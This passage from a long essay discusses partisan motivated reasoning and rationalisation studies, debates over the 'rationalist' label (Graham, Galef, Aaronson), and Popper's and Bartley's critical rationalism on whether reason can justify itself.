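| Prior, allowing for party | 0.20 (reliable) | 0.15 (barely reliable) |

Kahan's result did not reappear among the online workers, where skilled people did not lean harder on their party even before Tappin and colleagues accounted for priors. It did reappear in the more representative sample, but accounting for priors shrank it by two-fifths, from 0.10 to 0.06, and it was no longer statistically significant. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it first appears. The remaining 0.06 could still reflect some effect of loyalty, and the effect of the prior was itself only just significant (p = .049).

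Another study in the thesis separates hope from expectation more cleanly. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Tappin asked people whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win, and recruited as many people whose answers differed as people whose answers matched. Participants then read about polls that favoured Clinton or Trump and said how informative they found polls in general. Tappin could match 443 of them to reflection scores from unrelated research. Among people who expected Trump to win, high scorers judged polls more by whether the results fitted a firm expectation. Once Tappin allowed for expectations, high scorers' judgements depended less on which candidate they wanted. But among people who expected Clinton to win, high scorers were relatively less sensitive to their expectations.

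In the three studies reported in their published 2021 paper, Tappin and colleagues found that party loyalty had a robust effect on people's judgments even after they allowed for people's prior beliefs. They found no evidence that skill made this effect larger, and fairly consistent evidence that skill made people rely more on what they already believed. This doesn't show that skilled people relied on their prior beliefs correctly, because ratings of a test's validity don't show how much reliance would have been right.

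Group loyalty can also affect judgment without differences in prior beliefs. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* reports two experiments that randomly assigned identities to 1,411 American online workers, so the groups had no history and did not differ in what they knew. Participants were still more willing to accept information that suited their new group. This agrees with the direct effect of party that Tappin and colleagues found, and it is evidence against attributing all partisan disagreement to reasonable priors.

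### A motive to do the sum

The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, question whether Kahan's explanation of his gun-ban result involves any motivated reasoning. They accept for the sake of argument that the result is real, although a large American replication in 2023 did not find it.

Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as giving evidence more or less weight according to whether it suits one's group. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre looked for this at each step of his account. For example, a numerate Democrat who dislikes the quick answer works out the percentages and finds that gun bans go with falling crime. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre call this "motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning", because her loyalty made her do the calculation, but she did it exactly as she would have for data about skin cream.

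That leaves the numerate people who stopped at a wrong answer they liked. On Kahan's account, they felt no threat and so had no reason to continue. But numerate people do continue when the table is about skin cream, which doesn't threaten them either, and Kahan describes numeracy as a disposition to question one's own intuitions. His account therefore doesn't explain why such people would stop checking when the subject is guns. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre can only speculate that these people worry about what they might find. Even if so, they would be declining to reason, which is again different from giving evidence the wrong weight.

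Prior beliefs could explain, without any motive, why people read a table about guns differently from one about an imaginary skin cream. People have no opinion about the skin cream, so a careful person can rely only on the arithmetic. On guns, she already expects a certain answer. If her quick reading of the table agrees with it, she has two reasons to trust the reading, and if it disagrees, she has reason to suspect a mistake. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre similarly suggest that numerate people may also be better informed and have stronger grounds for their opinions, and so doubt the source of a surprising table. They add that if those grounds are bad, the reasoning will be poor but still not motivated.

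Some of this depends on how narrowly one defines motivated reasoning. If it includes any reasoning steered by a wish, then a person who checks only the answers she dislikes is engaged in it, even if every sum is correct. Her beliefs will end up as lopsided as those of someone who fudges the figures. The woman in the sceptics' society did this when she took the prayer study apart and forwarded the other one unread. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre recognise that something here seems irrational beyond mistakes in calculation, and they point to a growing number of philosophers who hold that a person can be at fault for failing to gather evidence within easy reach. Their narrower conclusion still holds up well. The fact that skilled people disagree more does not by itself show that loyalty has distorted anyone's judgment.

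### Inventing reasons after the fact

Nora had her belief before she saw the study, and the reasons she gave for doubting the study were her real ones. Rationalisation in the strict sense, where the reasons come afterwards, looks harder to defend, but Fiery Cushman, the Harvard psychologist who tested philosophers' moral judgments with Schwitzgebel, defends it.

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes a person who acts, then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and then adopts them. Psychologists have documented this many times. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between holiday destinations such as Greece and Thailand. Those who believed they had picked Greece came to like Greece more. People also think a horse is more likely to win once they have bet on it. The usual explanation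 is that a mismatch between thoughts and actions is unpleasant, so people change their thoughts to remove it. Cushman accepts this explanation but considers it incomplete, like saying that people eat because they are hungry. It doesn't explain why the mind works this way.

Rationalising can be useful because much behaviour comes from instinct, habit and custom, which carry information that people have never put into words. In Cushman's example, an infant crawls to a drop and pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, it has invented a reason that played no part in what it did. The conclusion is still true, because natural selection shaped the instinct in a world where falls kill. If people acted only on good reasons or by mistake, rationalising would do nothing but harm. Someone who wants biscuits, knows they are in the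 kitchen and walks into the living room by mistake should turn round. If she decides instead that she never wanted biscuits, she has made a second mistake.

Customs can work similarly. A cook who soaks kidney beans overnight because her mother did may say, when someone asks why, that unsoaked beans upset the stomach. She has only just thought of this reason, but it is roughly right.

Cushman calls rationalisation rational in two senses. First, it is beneficial on average and over time, although it fails in particular cases. Second, it resembles a legitimate kind of inference, in which people work out what a stranger wants and believes from how the stranger behaves. A person who rationalises draws the same kind of inference from her own behaviour, even though she did not have those wants and beliefs before she acted.

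The journal printed 26 commentaries with the article. Some commentators argued that the evidence for rationalisation is exaggerated, or that rationalisation is rare compared with ordinary reasoning. Others accepted the evidence but disputed the purpose, arguing that people make up reasons chiefly to protect their reputations, or that the reasons make people more predictable to others without making their beliefs more accurate. The most important objection here is that Cushman's account overlooks both the range and the harms of what people usually mean by rationalisation. Fred, with his rejected paper, and Dana, with her twenty-dollar bill, want something and are looking for permission, rather than learning something useful from an instinct. Shared rationalisations can also help a group excuse what it does to outsiders.

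In reply, Cushman distinguished two varieties of rationalisation, motivated reasoning in the traditional sense and the transfer of information from habit and instinct, which have different functions and consequences. Cushman also widened the theory to include reasons that people work out before they act, and gave more importance to the social benefits. This is a fair answer, but it gives up much of what the article's title seems to imply. The article deals mainly with reasons for actions and only briefly with reasons for beliefs, so it offers no general excuse for people who defend their assumptions.

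It may still help the woman in the sceptics' society a little. If she has watched dozens of prayer studies fall apart, her instant distrust of a new one is a habit with some evidence behind it, even if the objections she then writes down did not cause it. She has no similar experience to support her warmth towards the school programme. The same process can also produce false beliefs, as when someone who habitually crosses the road to avoid a certain group of people concludes that they must be dangerous.

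### Where the ninety per cent came from

Bayes' rule takes a prior and some evidence and returns a new probability. It doesn't explain how Nora arrived at her prior of 90% for H. She may have got there by reading earlier research fairly or because her friends ran the programme.

Kahan has used this point against the appeal to priors. On his account, people's wish to hold their group's beliefs produces both their priors and their verdicts on new evidence, so the two are correlated without one causing the other. If he is right, researchers who subtract the influence of priors, as Tappin and colleagues did, remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre acknowledge that a partisan's prior might come from motivated reasoning or might be perfectly rational, and that these experiments cannot distinguish the two cases. They quote Peter Ditto and colleagues, who call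 this problem an "empirical catch-22".

There is some evidence that group feeling does influence priors. *Group Identity and Belief Formation*, a CESifo working paper, reports online experiments with a representative sample of Americans around the 2020 presidential election. Participants' prior beliefs were tilted towards their own group, and they avoided the other group's sources of information.

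Nora's case does not depend on the harder question of whether anyone can fully justify a starting point. Suppose that a fair reading of the earlier research would have left her at 50%, but wishful thinking took her to 90%. When she reads the new study, she lowers her opinion of it by the right amount, correctly drops to 72%, and can explain each step. If she had started at 50%, the same study would have taken her to 22%. She was therefore 40 points too high before she read the study and is 50 points too high afterwards, even though she responded to it correctly. More independent studies with the same result would gradually close the gap, provided she keeps reading studies by people who disagree with her.

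## Whether to call oneself a rationalist

Nora may have got her 90% from the friends who ran the programme. If people take many of their starting beliefs from groups they belong to, they might do better to belong to fewer groups, or at least to stop thinking of themselves as members. The investor and essayist Paul Graham gave a well-known version of this advice, and people on LessWrong still disagree about whether it applies to calling oneself a "rationalist".

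### Graham's advice and its exception

Graham (2009), in *Keep Your Identity Small*, asks why almost any mention of religion on an online forum turns into a religious argument, when this doesn't happen with baking or the programming language Javascript. Part of the reason, he thinks, is that people feel they need some expertise to comment on Javascript, but only strong convictions to comment on religion or politics. He rejects the explanation that such questions have no right answer, because people argue just as badly about how much a government policy will cost.

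Graham concludes that religion and politics become part of people's identity, and that people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has. Whether this happens depends on the people, not the topic. Citizens of two countries that recently fought a battle would probably quarrel about it, but nobody today would know which side to take in a Bronze Age battle. Programmers quarrel over programming languages, and some conclude from this that all languages must be equally good. Graham thinks that is obviously false, since people can design a language well or badly, like anything else they make.

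Graham argues that if people can't think clearly about anything that has become part of their identity, they should let as few things into it as possible. "The more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you," he writes. In his view, even someone who thinks of herself as an X but tolerates Ys would do better not to consider herself an X at all.

Graham offers no data, and one step in his argument is shaky. He says that arguments about identity are partisan "by definition". If "identity" just means whatever people are partisan about, then the claim that identity makes them partisan is circular. His advice is useful only if people can recognise an identity before an argument starts, and for this he relies on the labels people give themselves. But people may adopt a label because they are already attached to a group, in which case dropping the label would change little.

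In a note, Graham allows that a few identities, such as "scientist", may be worth having. He says a scientist is committed only to following the evidence, and so isn't committed to natural selection in the way a biblical literalist is committed to rejecting it. He compares calling oneself a scientist to writing "NMI", for "no middle initial", on a form that asks for one, or to putting a sign in a cupboard that reads "this cupboard must be kept empty", which puts something in the cupboard, but not in the ordinary sense.

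By this standard, "rationalist" seems to earn the same exception, since devotion to reasoning well doesn't imply a position on prayer or gun control. But Graham is describing what the word commits a person to, and the people she spends time with may expect more of her than that. A biologist who rejected natural selection would still be following Graham's rule if she thought the evidence pointed that way, but most of her colleagues would stop taking her seriously. They would have good grounds, but she would still feel the pressure. So we need to know what other beliefs people have attached to being a rationalist.

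### A name for a method or for a crowd

People on LessWrong have disagreed about the name for years. Some would change only the ending. In *Let's rename ourselves the metacognitive movement*, a discussion of one proposed replacement, a participant says that members practise "rationality" and not "rationalism", because an "-ism" sounds political and "rationalism" already refers to the views of seventeenth-century philosophers. The two words are hard to separate, because many people who hear "rationalist" will think of someone who subscribes to rationalism, even though they understand that a physicist is someone who practises physics.

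In *Should we stop using the term rationalist* (2020), a member of the community proposed dropping the word for four reasons. It sounds self-aggrandising, as if the speaker claimed to be rational already. It has an older and more common meaning in philosophy. Members talk at length about artificial intelligence, Bayes' rule and utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that does the most good), not just about reasoning. And they no longer agree on what the word means. The member suggested "aspirationalist" as a replacement, or splitting the community into smaller groups with their own names.

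The objection about AI and utilitarianism is the one that damages Graham's exception, because it means that the word brings a set of opinions to mind. Another participant explained how this could happen. "Rationalist" can mean someone who practises a method of truth-seeking, including many scientists who have never heard of LessWrong or dislike it, or it can mean a member of a particular social circle. Most outsiders who know the word in its modern sense know it from meeting members of that circle, so a "label for a method / ideal naturally turns into a tribal marker".

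That participant proposed reserving "rationalist" for people who have seriously studied the skills of truth-seeking, and calling the social circle something like "LessWrong folk". Someone replied that outsiders would still call them "the rationalists". The explanation also counts against the other remedies. If a name for a method becomes a name for the crowd that uses it, "aspirationalist" would presumably have become one too.

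Some members call themselves "aspiring rationalists" to remind themselves that accurate beliefs take effort. They worry that people who call themselves plain "rationalists" will settle into a subculture, doing things the way their friends do them, and stop asking how to form accurate beliefs. The post *"Aspiring Rationalist" Considered Harmful* argues that "rationalist" never implied perfection, since guitarists don't claim to be Jimi Hendrix and people call someone a perfectionist who is far from perfect. It also argues that "aspiring" lets in people who make no effort, because an aspiring guitarist may only daydream about large audiences, while a guitarist has to play the guitar once in a while.

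Both sides want a name that makes people practise, but they disagree about which name does. A reply to the same post raises a problem for both. Guitarists can be recognised by skills that others can hear, and Catholics by the sacrament, but nearly everybody tries to think rationally from time to time. The commenter asks what somebody would have to do to *not* be a rationalist.

I think the comparison between "rationalist" and "scientist" is weakest on how people tell who belongs. A scientist has training, experiments and published papers that mark her as one. If good reasoning is hard to see and nearly everyone claims it, people will need other signs, and the easiest to read are who a person knows, which essays she has read and what she thinks about AI.

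Not all members of the community accept that it has shared opinions. In the discussion of "metacognitive movement", one participant objects to the word "movement", saying that LessWrong has no common ideology and shouldn't have one. The same person adds that if it *is* a movement, they deserve to be thrown out, since they often disagree with "the prevailing ideology". They may have been joking, but it is odd to refer to a prevailing ideology after saying that there isn't one.

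Another participant had a subtler objection to the new name. "Metacognition" means thinking about thinking, which is one way of reaching the truth but may not always be the best. Perhaps rationalists should sometimes deliberate less and trust their reflexes, and they would find this harder to accept if they had named themselves after deliberation. So people can become attached to a procedure as well as to a conclusion, and keep using it after it has stopped working.

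### Using an identity on purpose

Ben Landau-Taylor, a member of the community, replied to Graham on LessWrong in 2013. *Use Your Identity Carefully* calls Graham's essay wonderful but "only about 90% correct", because Graham considers only how identity affects beliefs, and not how it affects what people do. Landau-Taylor used to identify as someone who didn't wear jeans, and so didn't wear them even when they were plainly fine, despite having no false beliefs about them.

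In that example an identity gets in the way, but its influence can also be useful. Landau-Taylor argues that people should not want to constrain their beliefs, which ought to follow the evidence, but have good reason to constrain their actions, since they often fail to do what they have decided to do. Landau-Taylor spent months cultivating an identity as a person who makes events happen. Now the thought "I wish people were doing X" leads straight to gathering a group to do it, and the events have included a tree-climbing expedition and a large meetup in Boston.

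Landau-Taylor compares identity to a bandsaw, which is dangerous but sometimes the best tool for the job. An identity is hard to change, can be hard to notice, and has unintended effects. Before adopting one, a person should ask how it would affect her beliefs as well as her actions, and whether something safer would work. Landau-Taylor thinks most identities are a hindrance, so the disagreement with Graham is narrow.

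The argument fits "rationalist" better than it fits most names, because searching for flaws in a study whose findings you like is something a person does, and it is tedious. If the woman in the sceptics' society had thought of herself as someone who always does this, she might have opened the school study before forwarding it. Her identity would have committed her to checking the study while leaving her free to reach any conclusion.

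But it would not have left her free to revise all her beliefs. A person who identifies as someone who checks will also want to believe that she has checked, and that is the belief she most needs to be able to give up. The woman already saw herself as going where the evidence leads, which may be why it never occurred to her to look into the school study. Ståhl and colleagues found that people who call rationality important hold a slightly rosier view of themselves, which is weak evidence for the same worry.

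In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), Julia Galef offers a version of the idea that tries to deal with this. Galef co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning. She contrasts soldiers, who defend a position, with scouts, who want to find out what is there. She advises people to hold their group labels lightly and to take pride in being scouts.

Galef told the physicist Sean Carroll, in the interview *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*, that she had followed Graham's advice and refused to call herself an effective altruist, a member of the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. When people asked, she would say she was just a big fan who worked with them and agreed with them, which became awkward. She also came to think that people who support a cause can help it by saying so, and that a world where nobody joined anything would be worse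 off.

So she now recommends using the label while keeping the movement's beliefs separate from one's own and noticing where they differ. She describes a man who used to feel compelled to jump into online arguments whenever someone was wrong about feminism. He still calls himself a feminist if asked, but he no longer takes criticism of feminism as criticism of himself, and if the critics are right, he wants to know.

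Not everyone can hold an identity lightly, or wants to. *Hold your identity up to the light*, a librarian's post on the HxLibraries blog, describes a reader who closed her laptop and walked away from her desk at the phrase, because her identity is a central source of pride and meaning for her. This objection seems to me stronger for religion or ethnicity than for "rationalist", which people usually take up as adults. Still, some members of the rationalist community have their friends, housing and work there, so the name is hard for them to hold lightly.

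For the second part of her advice, Galef relies on stories of people who changed their minds. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, retells several. Jerry Taylor, a professional climate sceptic, began to doubt his position during a television debate, looked into it and became an environmental activist. Bethany Brookshire, a scientist, complained online that men addressed her as "Ms." and women as "Dr.", then checked her old emails and found that men were more likely to use "Dr.". Richard Dawkins tells of an elderly Oxford zoologist who had long maintained that the Golgi apparatus, a structure in cells, was an illusion. After hearing a visitor present strong evidence that it was real, the zoologist walked to the front, shook the visitor's hand and told him, "I have been wrong these fifteen years", and the audience applauded.

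Galef argues that these people identified as scouts more than as climate sceptics or Golgi sceptics, so clinging to a mistake would have hurt them more than admitting it. Rational Animations' *When beliefs become identities, truth-seeking becomes hard*, a video script based on her book, compares this to studying mathematics, which comes more easily to people who see themselves as good at it. Alexander thinks much of the effect comes from the company of people one admires. In his reading, Galef gives her readers a new set of people to imagine watching them.

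The stories can't show that the scout identity caused the change, because Galef chose people who had changed their minds, and we don't hear about people with the same pride who never did. It is also easy to applaud Taylor for coming to accept climate change, or the zoologist for coming to accept the Golgi apparatus, because most of Galef's readers would already have held those views. Brookshire is a better case, because she gave up a claim that had gone viral. So is Luke, a blogger in the book who decided that one of his posts had been harmful, knowing that he would annoy the readers who had defended it.

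### Aaronson takes the name

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, declined the rationalist label for years and accepted it in June 2025. *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now* is the most candid account of such a decision I know of. At a rationalist blogging conference in Berkeley, he told Alexander that he was ready to become a rationalist and asked if there was an initiation ritual. Alexander replied that Aaronson had been initiated a decade earlier without realising it, then corrected this to two decades.

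Aaronson gives four reasons for having held back from calling himself a rationalist. He couldn't see why rationalists were so preoccupied with the possibility that AI would soon surpass humans. He was a married professor with children, while they were mostly in their twenties and living in group houses. The community seemed a little like a cult, with Yudkowsky as its guru. His deepest reason was fear that people whose approval he craved, including academic colleagues, would sneer at him.

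Each reason stopped persuading him. Progress in AI convinced him that the rationalists had been right to worry and, if anything, had expected it to come later than it did. Many of them now have children. At the conference he watched people argue with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone else. He also came to care less about sneers. In a comment below the post, he adds that he didn't invent the name and that he dislikes it when people score points by refusing to use the accepted name for something. Others who have come to accept the word give similar reasons, that nobody in particular chose it and that refusing it mostly confuses the listener.

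None of Aaronson's four reasons is Graham's worry that a label clouds one's thinking. He was deciding whether to be publicly associated with a group, and by his own account he had already shared its outlook and most of its opinions fifteen years earlier. His fear of sneers also runs counter to Graham's advice, because he declined the name partly to protect his standing among academics, which was itself a form of group loyalty.

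He insists that his beliefs have not changed. As a rationalist, he first argued with other rationalists about his view that the physics of living brains might hold a clue to consciousness, a topic he picked partly because it seemed to be his biggest disagreement with their consensus. He compares himself to a newspaper that investigates the tycoon who has just bought it, to prove that it can. This is a good habit, but he was writing about a week after the conference, and any effect of belonging would take longer to appear.

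Aaronson's treatment of critics is less reassuring. He asks how many of the "sneerers" are living fulfilled lives and guesses from their angry posts that few are, but this has no bearing on whether they are right. He answers the charge that rationalists harm other people by describing conference sessions on parenting, dating and moderate politics. Conference visitors see a community at its best, and they would not have seen how several rationalist groups went wrong. Galef suggests that we distrust ourselves when we can't name a critic we find reasonable, and Aaronson gives most of his space to unreasonable ones. Rational Animations, in its summary of Galef, describes how mockery makes people prouder of the belief they are mocked for. After years of sneers, Aaronson had reason to feel this pride, and he would find it hard to distinguish from having been right.

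### What the pride attaches to

People who take pride in a method of reasoning should be glad when a friend uses it well, even if the friend reaches an unpopular conclusion. If their pride has shifted to the conclusions, they will sincerely believe that the friend reasoned badly, and they will still feel loyal to good reasoning.

Graham assumes that the word "scientist" will not come to imply particular beliefs, but the LessWrong participant who saw a method's name turning into a tribal marker thought that such words rarely stay neutral. One reason to side with the participant is that a group that reasons together for years will agree on some things, and newcomers will meet those agreements before they have mastered the method. They can adopt the conclusions in an afternoon, but learning how to reach them takes much longer. If agreeing wins them friends, many could stop there and honestly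 believe that they had learned to reason.

Rationalists can reply that a method that works should lead people to shared conclusions. Chemists agree about the periodic table, and nobody takes this as a sign of tribalism. Rationalists took AI seriously early, and events have supported their view far more than that of the people who laughed. So we can't tell from agreement alone which kind of pride people have.

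We could tell by watching how people treat someone who leaves. Suppose two members of the community each publish an equally careful account of changing their mind on a question where most members agree. One has moved towards the majority and the other away from it. We ask readers to rate how well each person reasoned. Readers will probably favour the one who moved towards their own view, but Nora would do that too, without loyalty to anyone, because she would think an argument against her beliefs was more likely to contain a mistake.

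We therefore need a comparison group of outsiders who hold the majority's view just as confidently but don't identify with the community. If members are harsher than these outsiders on the person who left, their identity has become tied to the conclusion. If members are kinder, then Galef is right that pride in changing one's mind can outweigh disagreement with the result. The test is imperfect because members may know arguments that the outsiders don't, but I would trust it over people's own reports of what they feel loyal to.

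### Whether refusing the name helps

The best evidence on refusing a label comes from American politics. In *Motivated Independence?*, Hawkins and Nosek (2012) measured the hidden party loyalty of self-described Independents with an Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words using two keys. Someone who sorts faster when words about Democrats share a key with words about herself counts as implicitly Democratic (HuffPost, *Just How Independent Are Independent Voters?*). The Independents' average score was near zero (0.10), but their scores varied widely (standard deviation 0.47), so many leaned toward one party or the other.

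Participants then read a newspaper article describing two competing welfare policies or, in the second study, two special education policies. Hawkins and Nosek varied which party was named as proposing each policy. Independents with an implicit Democratic identity rated a policy higher when they read that Democrats had proposed it, even though they did not call themselves Democrats.

This is a fair warning that avoiding a word may not be enough, but it is less decisive about Graham's advice. People call themselves Independents for many reasons, such as dislike of both parties, and few do it to think more clearly. Someone who trusts Democrats on welfare might also reasonably treat a party's name as a hint about a policy she doesn't fully understand. The result shows that loyalty can survive without the label, but not whether the label would increase it.

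Galef's experience with effective altruism points the same way. While she refused the name, she still agreed with the movement and worked with it, and the refusal mainly made her sentences longer. The feminist she interviewed kept the name but lost the urge to defend it. In these two cases, at least, using the name did not go along with loyalty to the movement.

A LessWrong post called *Two kinds of agency* helps to explain why. If I think of myself as kind and someone shows me that I'm not, I can settle the conflict myself, by changing my self-image or resolving to do better. But if my beliefs make other people treat me as an enemy, the threat comes from them, and changing how I see myself won't remove it. Graham's advice is about a person's self-image. The incentive in Kahan's theory comes from how her friends will treat her, so it remains if she gives up the label but keeps the friends.

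If the woman in the sceptics' society stopped calling herself a sceptic but kept attending the meetings, she would still find it awkward to say that the prayer study had convinced her. She might even be worse off, because without the label she would have less reason to suspect herself of taking sides.

We could test whether refusing the name does any good by adding a third group to the comparison above, made up of regulars who go to the same meetings and read the same essays but decline to call themselves rationalists. If they judge the person who left as harshly as self-described members do, refusing the name has only hidden their loyalty. If they judge like the outsiders, refusing the name may have removed the loyalty, or people with less loyalty may be the ones who refuse it. To separate those two explanations, a researcher would have to ask a randomly chosen half of the members to stop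 using the word for a year, then give everyone the same two accounts to judge.

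## Whether reason can justify its own starting points

A rationalist could stop using the label, and even leave her rationalist friends, and still trust argument and evidence. Suppose a woman in a sceptics' society has often asked a religious neighbour for his reasons, and one day he asks why she thinks evidence is the way to find things out. If she points to how well evidence has worked, she is using evidence to defend evidence. She also trusted it long before he asked, so any reason she gives now will be one she found for a belief she already held, which looks a good deal like rationalising.

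### The "you too" argument

Philosophers call the neighbour's reply the *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". It goes like this:

1. A person justifies a belief by giving a reason for it.
2. The reason is another belief, so she has to justify that as well.
3. If she carries on, her reasons either go on for ever, come back to one she has already used, or stop at something she doesn't justify.
4. Nobody can give endless reasons, and arguing in a circle proves nothing, so everybody stops somewhere.
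5. The rationalist therefore stops too, at her trust in argument and evidence.
6. Holding a belief without justification is what she calls faith when other people do it.
7. So she has no right to reproach the believer for his.

Greek sceptics knew the first four steps and concluded that people should suspend judgment. Most people who use the argument today want to keep their beliefs and stop others from criticising them. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) that they tend to say "science is based on faith too" in an angry, triumphant tone, which is strange if they think faith is a good thing. But believers can be inconsistent about faith and still be right that rationalists rely on it too.

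### Popper's faith in reason

The philosopher Karl Popper accepts the argument as far as step 6. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he first considers a more ambitious rationalism, whose followers accept only what argument or experience can support. They can't support that rule by argument or experience without assuming that argument and experience count, so by their own standard they should discard it. *Miller's Defence of Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism* (Cíntora, 2004) discusses a milder rule, which counts justified beliefs as rational but doesn't require a rational person to justify everything. This avoids the contradiction, but it would let someone hold an absurd belief without justification and still count as rational.

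Popper concluded that nobody comes to accept reason by reasoning. He called the first step "an irrational faith in reason" and thought rationalists should admit to it. However, he rejected step 7 because he thought some leaps of faith were morally worse than others. He believed that people who scorn argument will end up settling their disputes by violence, which makes the choice a moral one. A person can't prove that she ought to choose reason, but she can imagine the consequences of each choice and judge by her conscience which she could accept.

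Cíntora objects that someone who weighs consequences in this way is already reasoning, and so has already chosen reason. Consciences also differ, and many SS men did not think of Auschwitz as a crime. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, similarly argues that picturing consequences is no use without a standard for judging them. Cornelissen also notices how Popper recruits his readers. Popper recommends impartial discussion but makes it sound like a side to join by appealing to their fear and pride, dividing people into friends and enemies of the open society, and warning that "we can return to the beasts".

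*Can Rationality Justify Itself?* (2003) examines the philosopher Harvey Siegel's view that rationalists need no such faith. He argues that anyone who seriously asks why she should be rational is asking for reasons, and so already accepts that reasons count. This is a good answer to the neighbour if he really wants to know, but it doesn't work on someone who never asks the question.

### Bartley gives up justification

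William Bartley, a student of Popper's, thought his teacher had conceded the point. He reasoned that if a rationalist may make one irrational commitment, a Christian or a fascist may make another, and nobody can object. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962), Bartley argued that Popper and the believer both wrongly assumed that a belief must be justified to be rational. Popper had shown that scientists can learn by refuting theories they could never prove. Bartley extended this to everything, including the practice of criticism.

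Bartley held that nobody justifies anything, and that a person is rational if she keeps all her positions open to criticism. He called this comprehensively critical rationalism, and later pancritical rationalism. A pancritical rationalist may have strong convictions, but she never ends an argument by appealing to faith, and is "committed, attached, addicted, to no position".

This would achieve nothing if criticism needed a foundation as much as justification does. Miller (2007) explains in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* why it doesn't. An argument for a claim is worthless if it assumes the claim, but an argument against a claim can start by assuming it, because if the claim leads to a contradiction, something is wrong with it. Similarly, a witness can't establish his honesty by saying that he is honest, but he can discredit himself by saying that he was in both Leeds and London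 at noon. So the woman can use reason to look for faults in reason, even though she can't use it to prove that reason works.

According to *Pancritical rationalism*, a critical account of Bartley's view, he did not mind how a person came to be a rationalist, even if it was by an arbitrary method such as tossing yarrow stalks, as people do to consult the *I Ching*. The woman may trust evidence because her parents did or because she liked the people at the sceptics' society, and this would not count against her. But it would count against her if she heard a serious objection that she couldn't answer and carried on as before.

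This turns rationalism from a creed into a practice. A creed requires its members to accept a first article, and an opponent can always ask what that article rests on. Bartley's rationalist doesn't have to accept one. She states her positions so that others can attack them, listens to the attacks, and gives up what she can't defend. Miller describes taking up reason as "a free act, open to criticism, and to cancellation". She can't reproach a religious neighbour for lacking proof, because she lacks it too, but she can complain if he refuses to discuss his religion. If he is willing to hear arguments against it, he is doing what Bartley asks, and she has no complaint about his method.

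Agassi (2012), in *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified*, tries to settle the quarrel between Popper and Bartley. He argues that once Popper had lowered the standard of rationality from proof to openness to criticism, he didn't need to say that rationalism also takes a leap of faith, because only people who demand proof need one. Agassi also finds a flaw in the "you too" argument that believers use against rationalists. Everyone leaves some assumptions unexamined some of the time, but believers who use this argument exempt their own deliberately and permanently. Agassi prefers to treat rationalism as a working hypothesis, which a person can act on without having faith in it.

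### Can the position lose?

Bartley said that someone could refute him by showing that a critical rationalist relies on some standard that nobody can criticise. John Watkins, another of Popper's followers, replied in *Comprehensively Critical Rationalism* (1969) and later papers that no objection could succeed, because Bartley could treat each one as showing that his position is open to criticism. Popper's followers regard it as a defect in a theory if nothing could refute it.

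Bartley replied, in substance, that openness to criticism is only a condition for holding a position rationally, and that a position can meet this condition and still be refuted. His book suggests how this might happen to pancritical rationalism itself. He recommends asking whether a theory solves the problem that prompted it or only moves the problem elsewhere, and a critic could conclude that pancritical rationalism does not solve its problem. For instance, she might find that people who hold everything open to criticism never settle anything, or that a persuasive crank can easily mislead them. Watkins is right about the one objection that Bartley put forward, which does seem to defeat itself, but wrong to suppose that no other objection could succeed.

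The philosopher John Post found a tighter version of the problem. The rule "Every position is open to criticism" applies to itself, so it implies the corollary "That rule is open to criticism". If somebody showed that the corollary was false, they would also show that the rule was false, because the rule implies the corollary. But showing that the rule is false is a way of criticising it, so the rule would be open to criticism and the corollary would be true. Every successful criticism of the corollary would therefore prove it, so nobody can successfully criticise it. This means that at least one position is not open to criticism, and the rule is false.

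Bartley accepted this reasoning. He compared it to self-referential paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", and said that logicians had several ways of dealing with those, such as forbidding statements to refer to themselves. Cíntora objects that Bartley never showed that any of these would work. Miller tried to do better by distinguishing the positions a person adopts from the statements that follow from them. Testable scientific theories have untestable consequences, and nobody counts this against them. Likewise, a rationalist has to keep her rule open to criticism, but not everything the rule implies. Cíntora replies that Miller gives no independent way of telling positions from mere statements. He adds that the believer can now say "you too" again, because if rationalists may exempt one of their core assumptions from criticism, the believer may do the same.

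Cíntora concludes that Popper's admitted faith is the better option. Post's argument does refute the rule as a general statement, at least if "open to criticism" means "could be shown to be false", but it does much less damage to the practice. Unlike the believer, who decides not to discuss his core assumption, the rationalist lets anyone examine the corollary and look for a mistake in Post's proof. Lee Kelly makes a similar distinction in a blog post, *A Pancritical Paradox?* (2011). Some truths, such as those of logic, can't be false, and a person can know this and still listen seriously to someone who disputes one of them.

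Logic is the hardest case. Bartley held that people cannot test logic along with their other beliefs, because they need it to draw any conclusion from a test. Miller goes further and would treat the rules of inference as guesses, inviting everyone to look for counterexamples. For example, one might guess that if A implies C, and C is true, then A is true. Someone who thinks the Amazon is the greatest river in the world in every respect will agree that if it isn't the longest river, it is still the most voluminous, and also that it is the most voluminous. She won't agree that it isn't the longest, so the rule fails. This shows that people can criticise some rules of inference, though this one is a centuries-old fallacy and easy to refute.

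Hauptli (1991), in *A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism*, raises a further difficulty. Bartley had compared his rationalist to a democracy that can vote itself out of existence, because she could be argued out of rationalism. But pancritical rationalists must treat every criticism as provisional, including one that persuades them to stop being rationalists. Once they have stopped, they no longer have any reason to reconsider that criticism, so it isn't provisional. Hauptli takes this to show that pancritical rationalists can't treat every criticism as provisional. However, a rule about how to behave while one is a rationalist doesn't have to bind people who have stopped being rationalists.

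Agassi has a different worry that is harder to dismiss. Medieval scholastics were formidable critics of one another's arguments but, in his view, made little progress because they agreed not to question their shared framework. People can therefore spend their lives criticising without ever examining the beliefs that matter most. Bartley's definition describes only what a rationalist is willing to do. The woman in the sceptics' society would have been willing to hear objections to the school study, but it did not occur to her to look for any.

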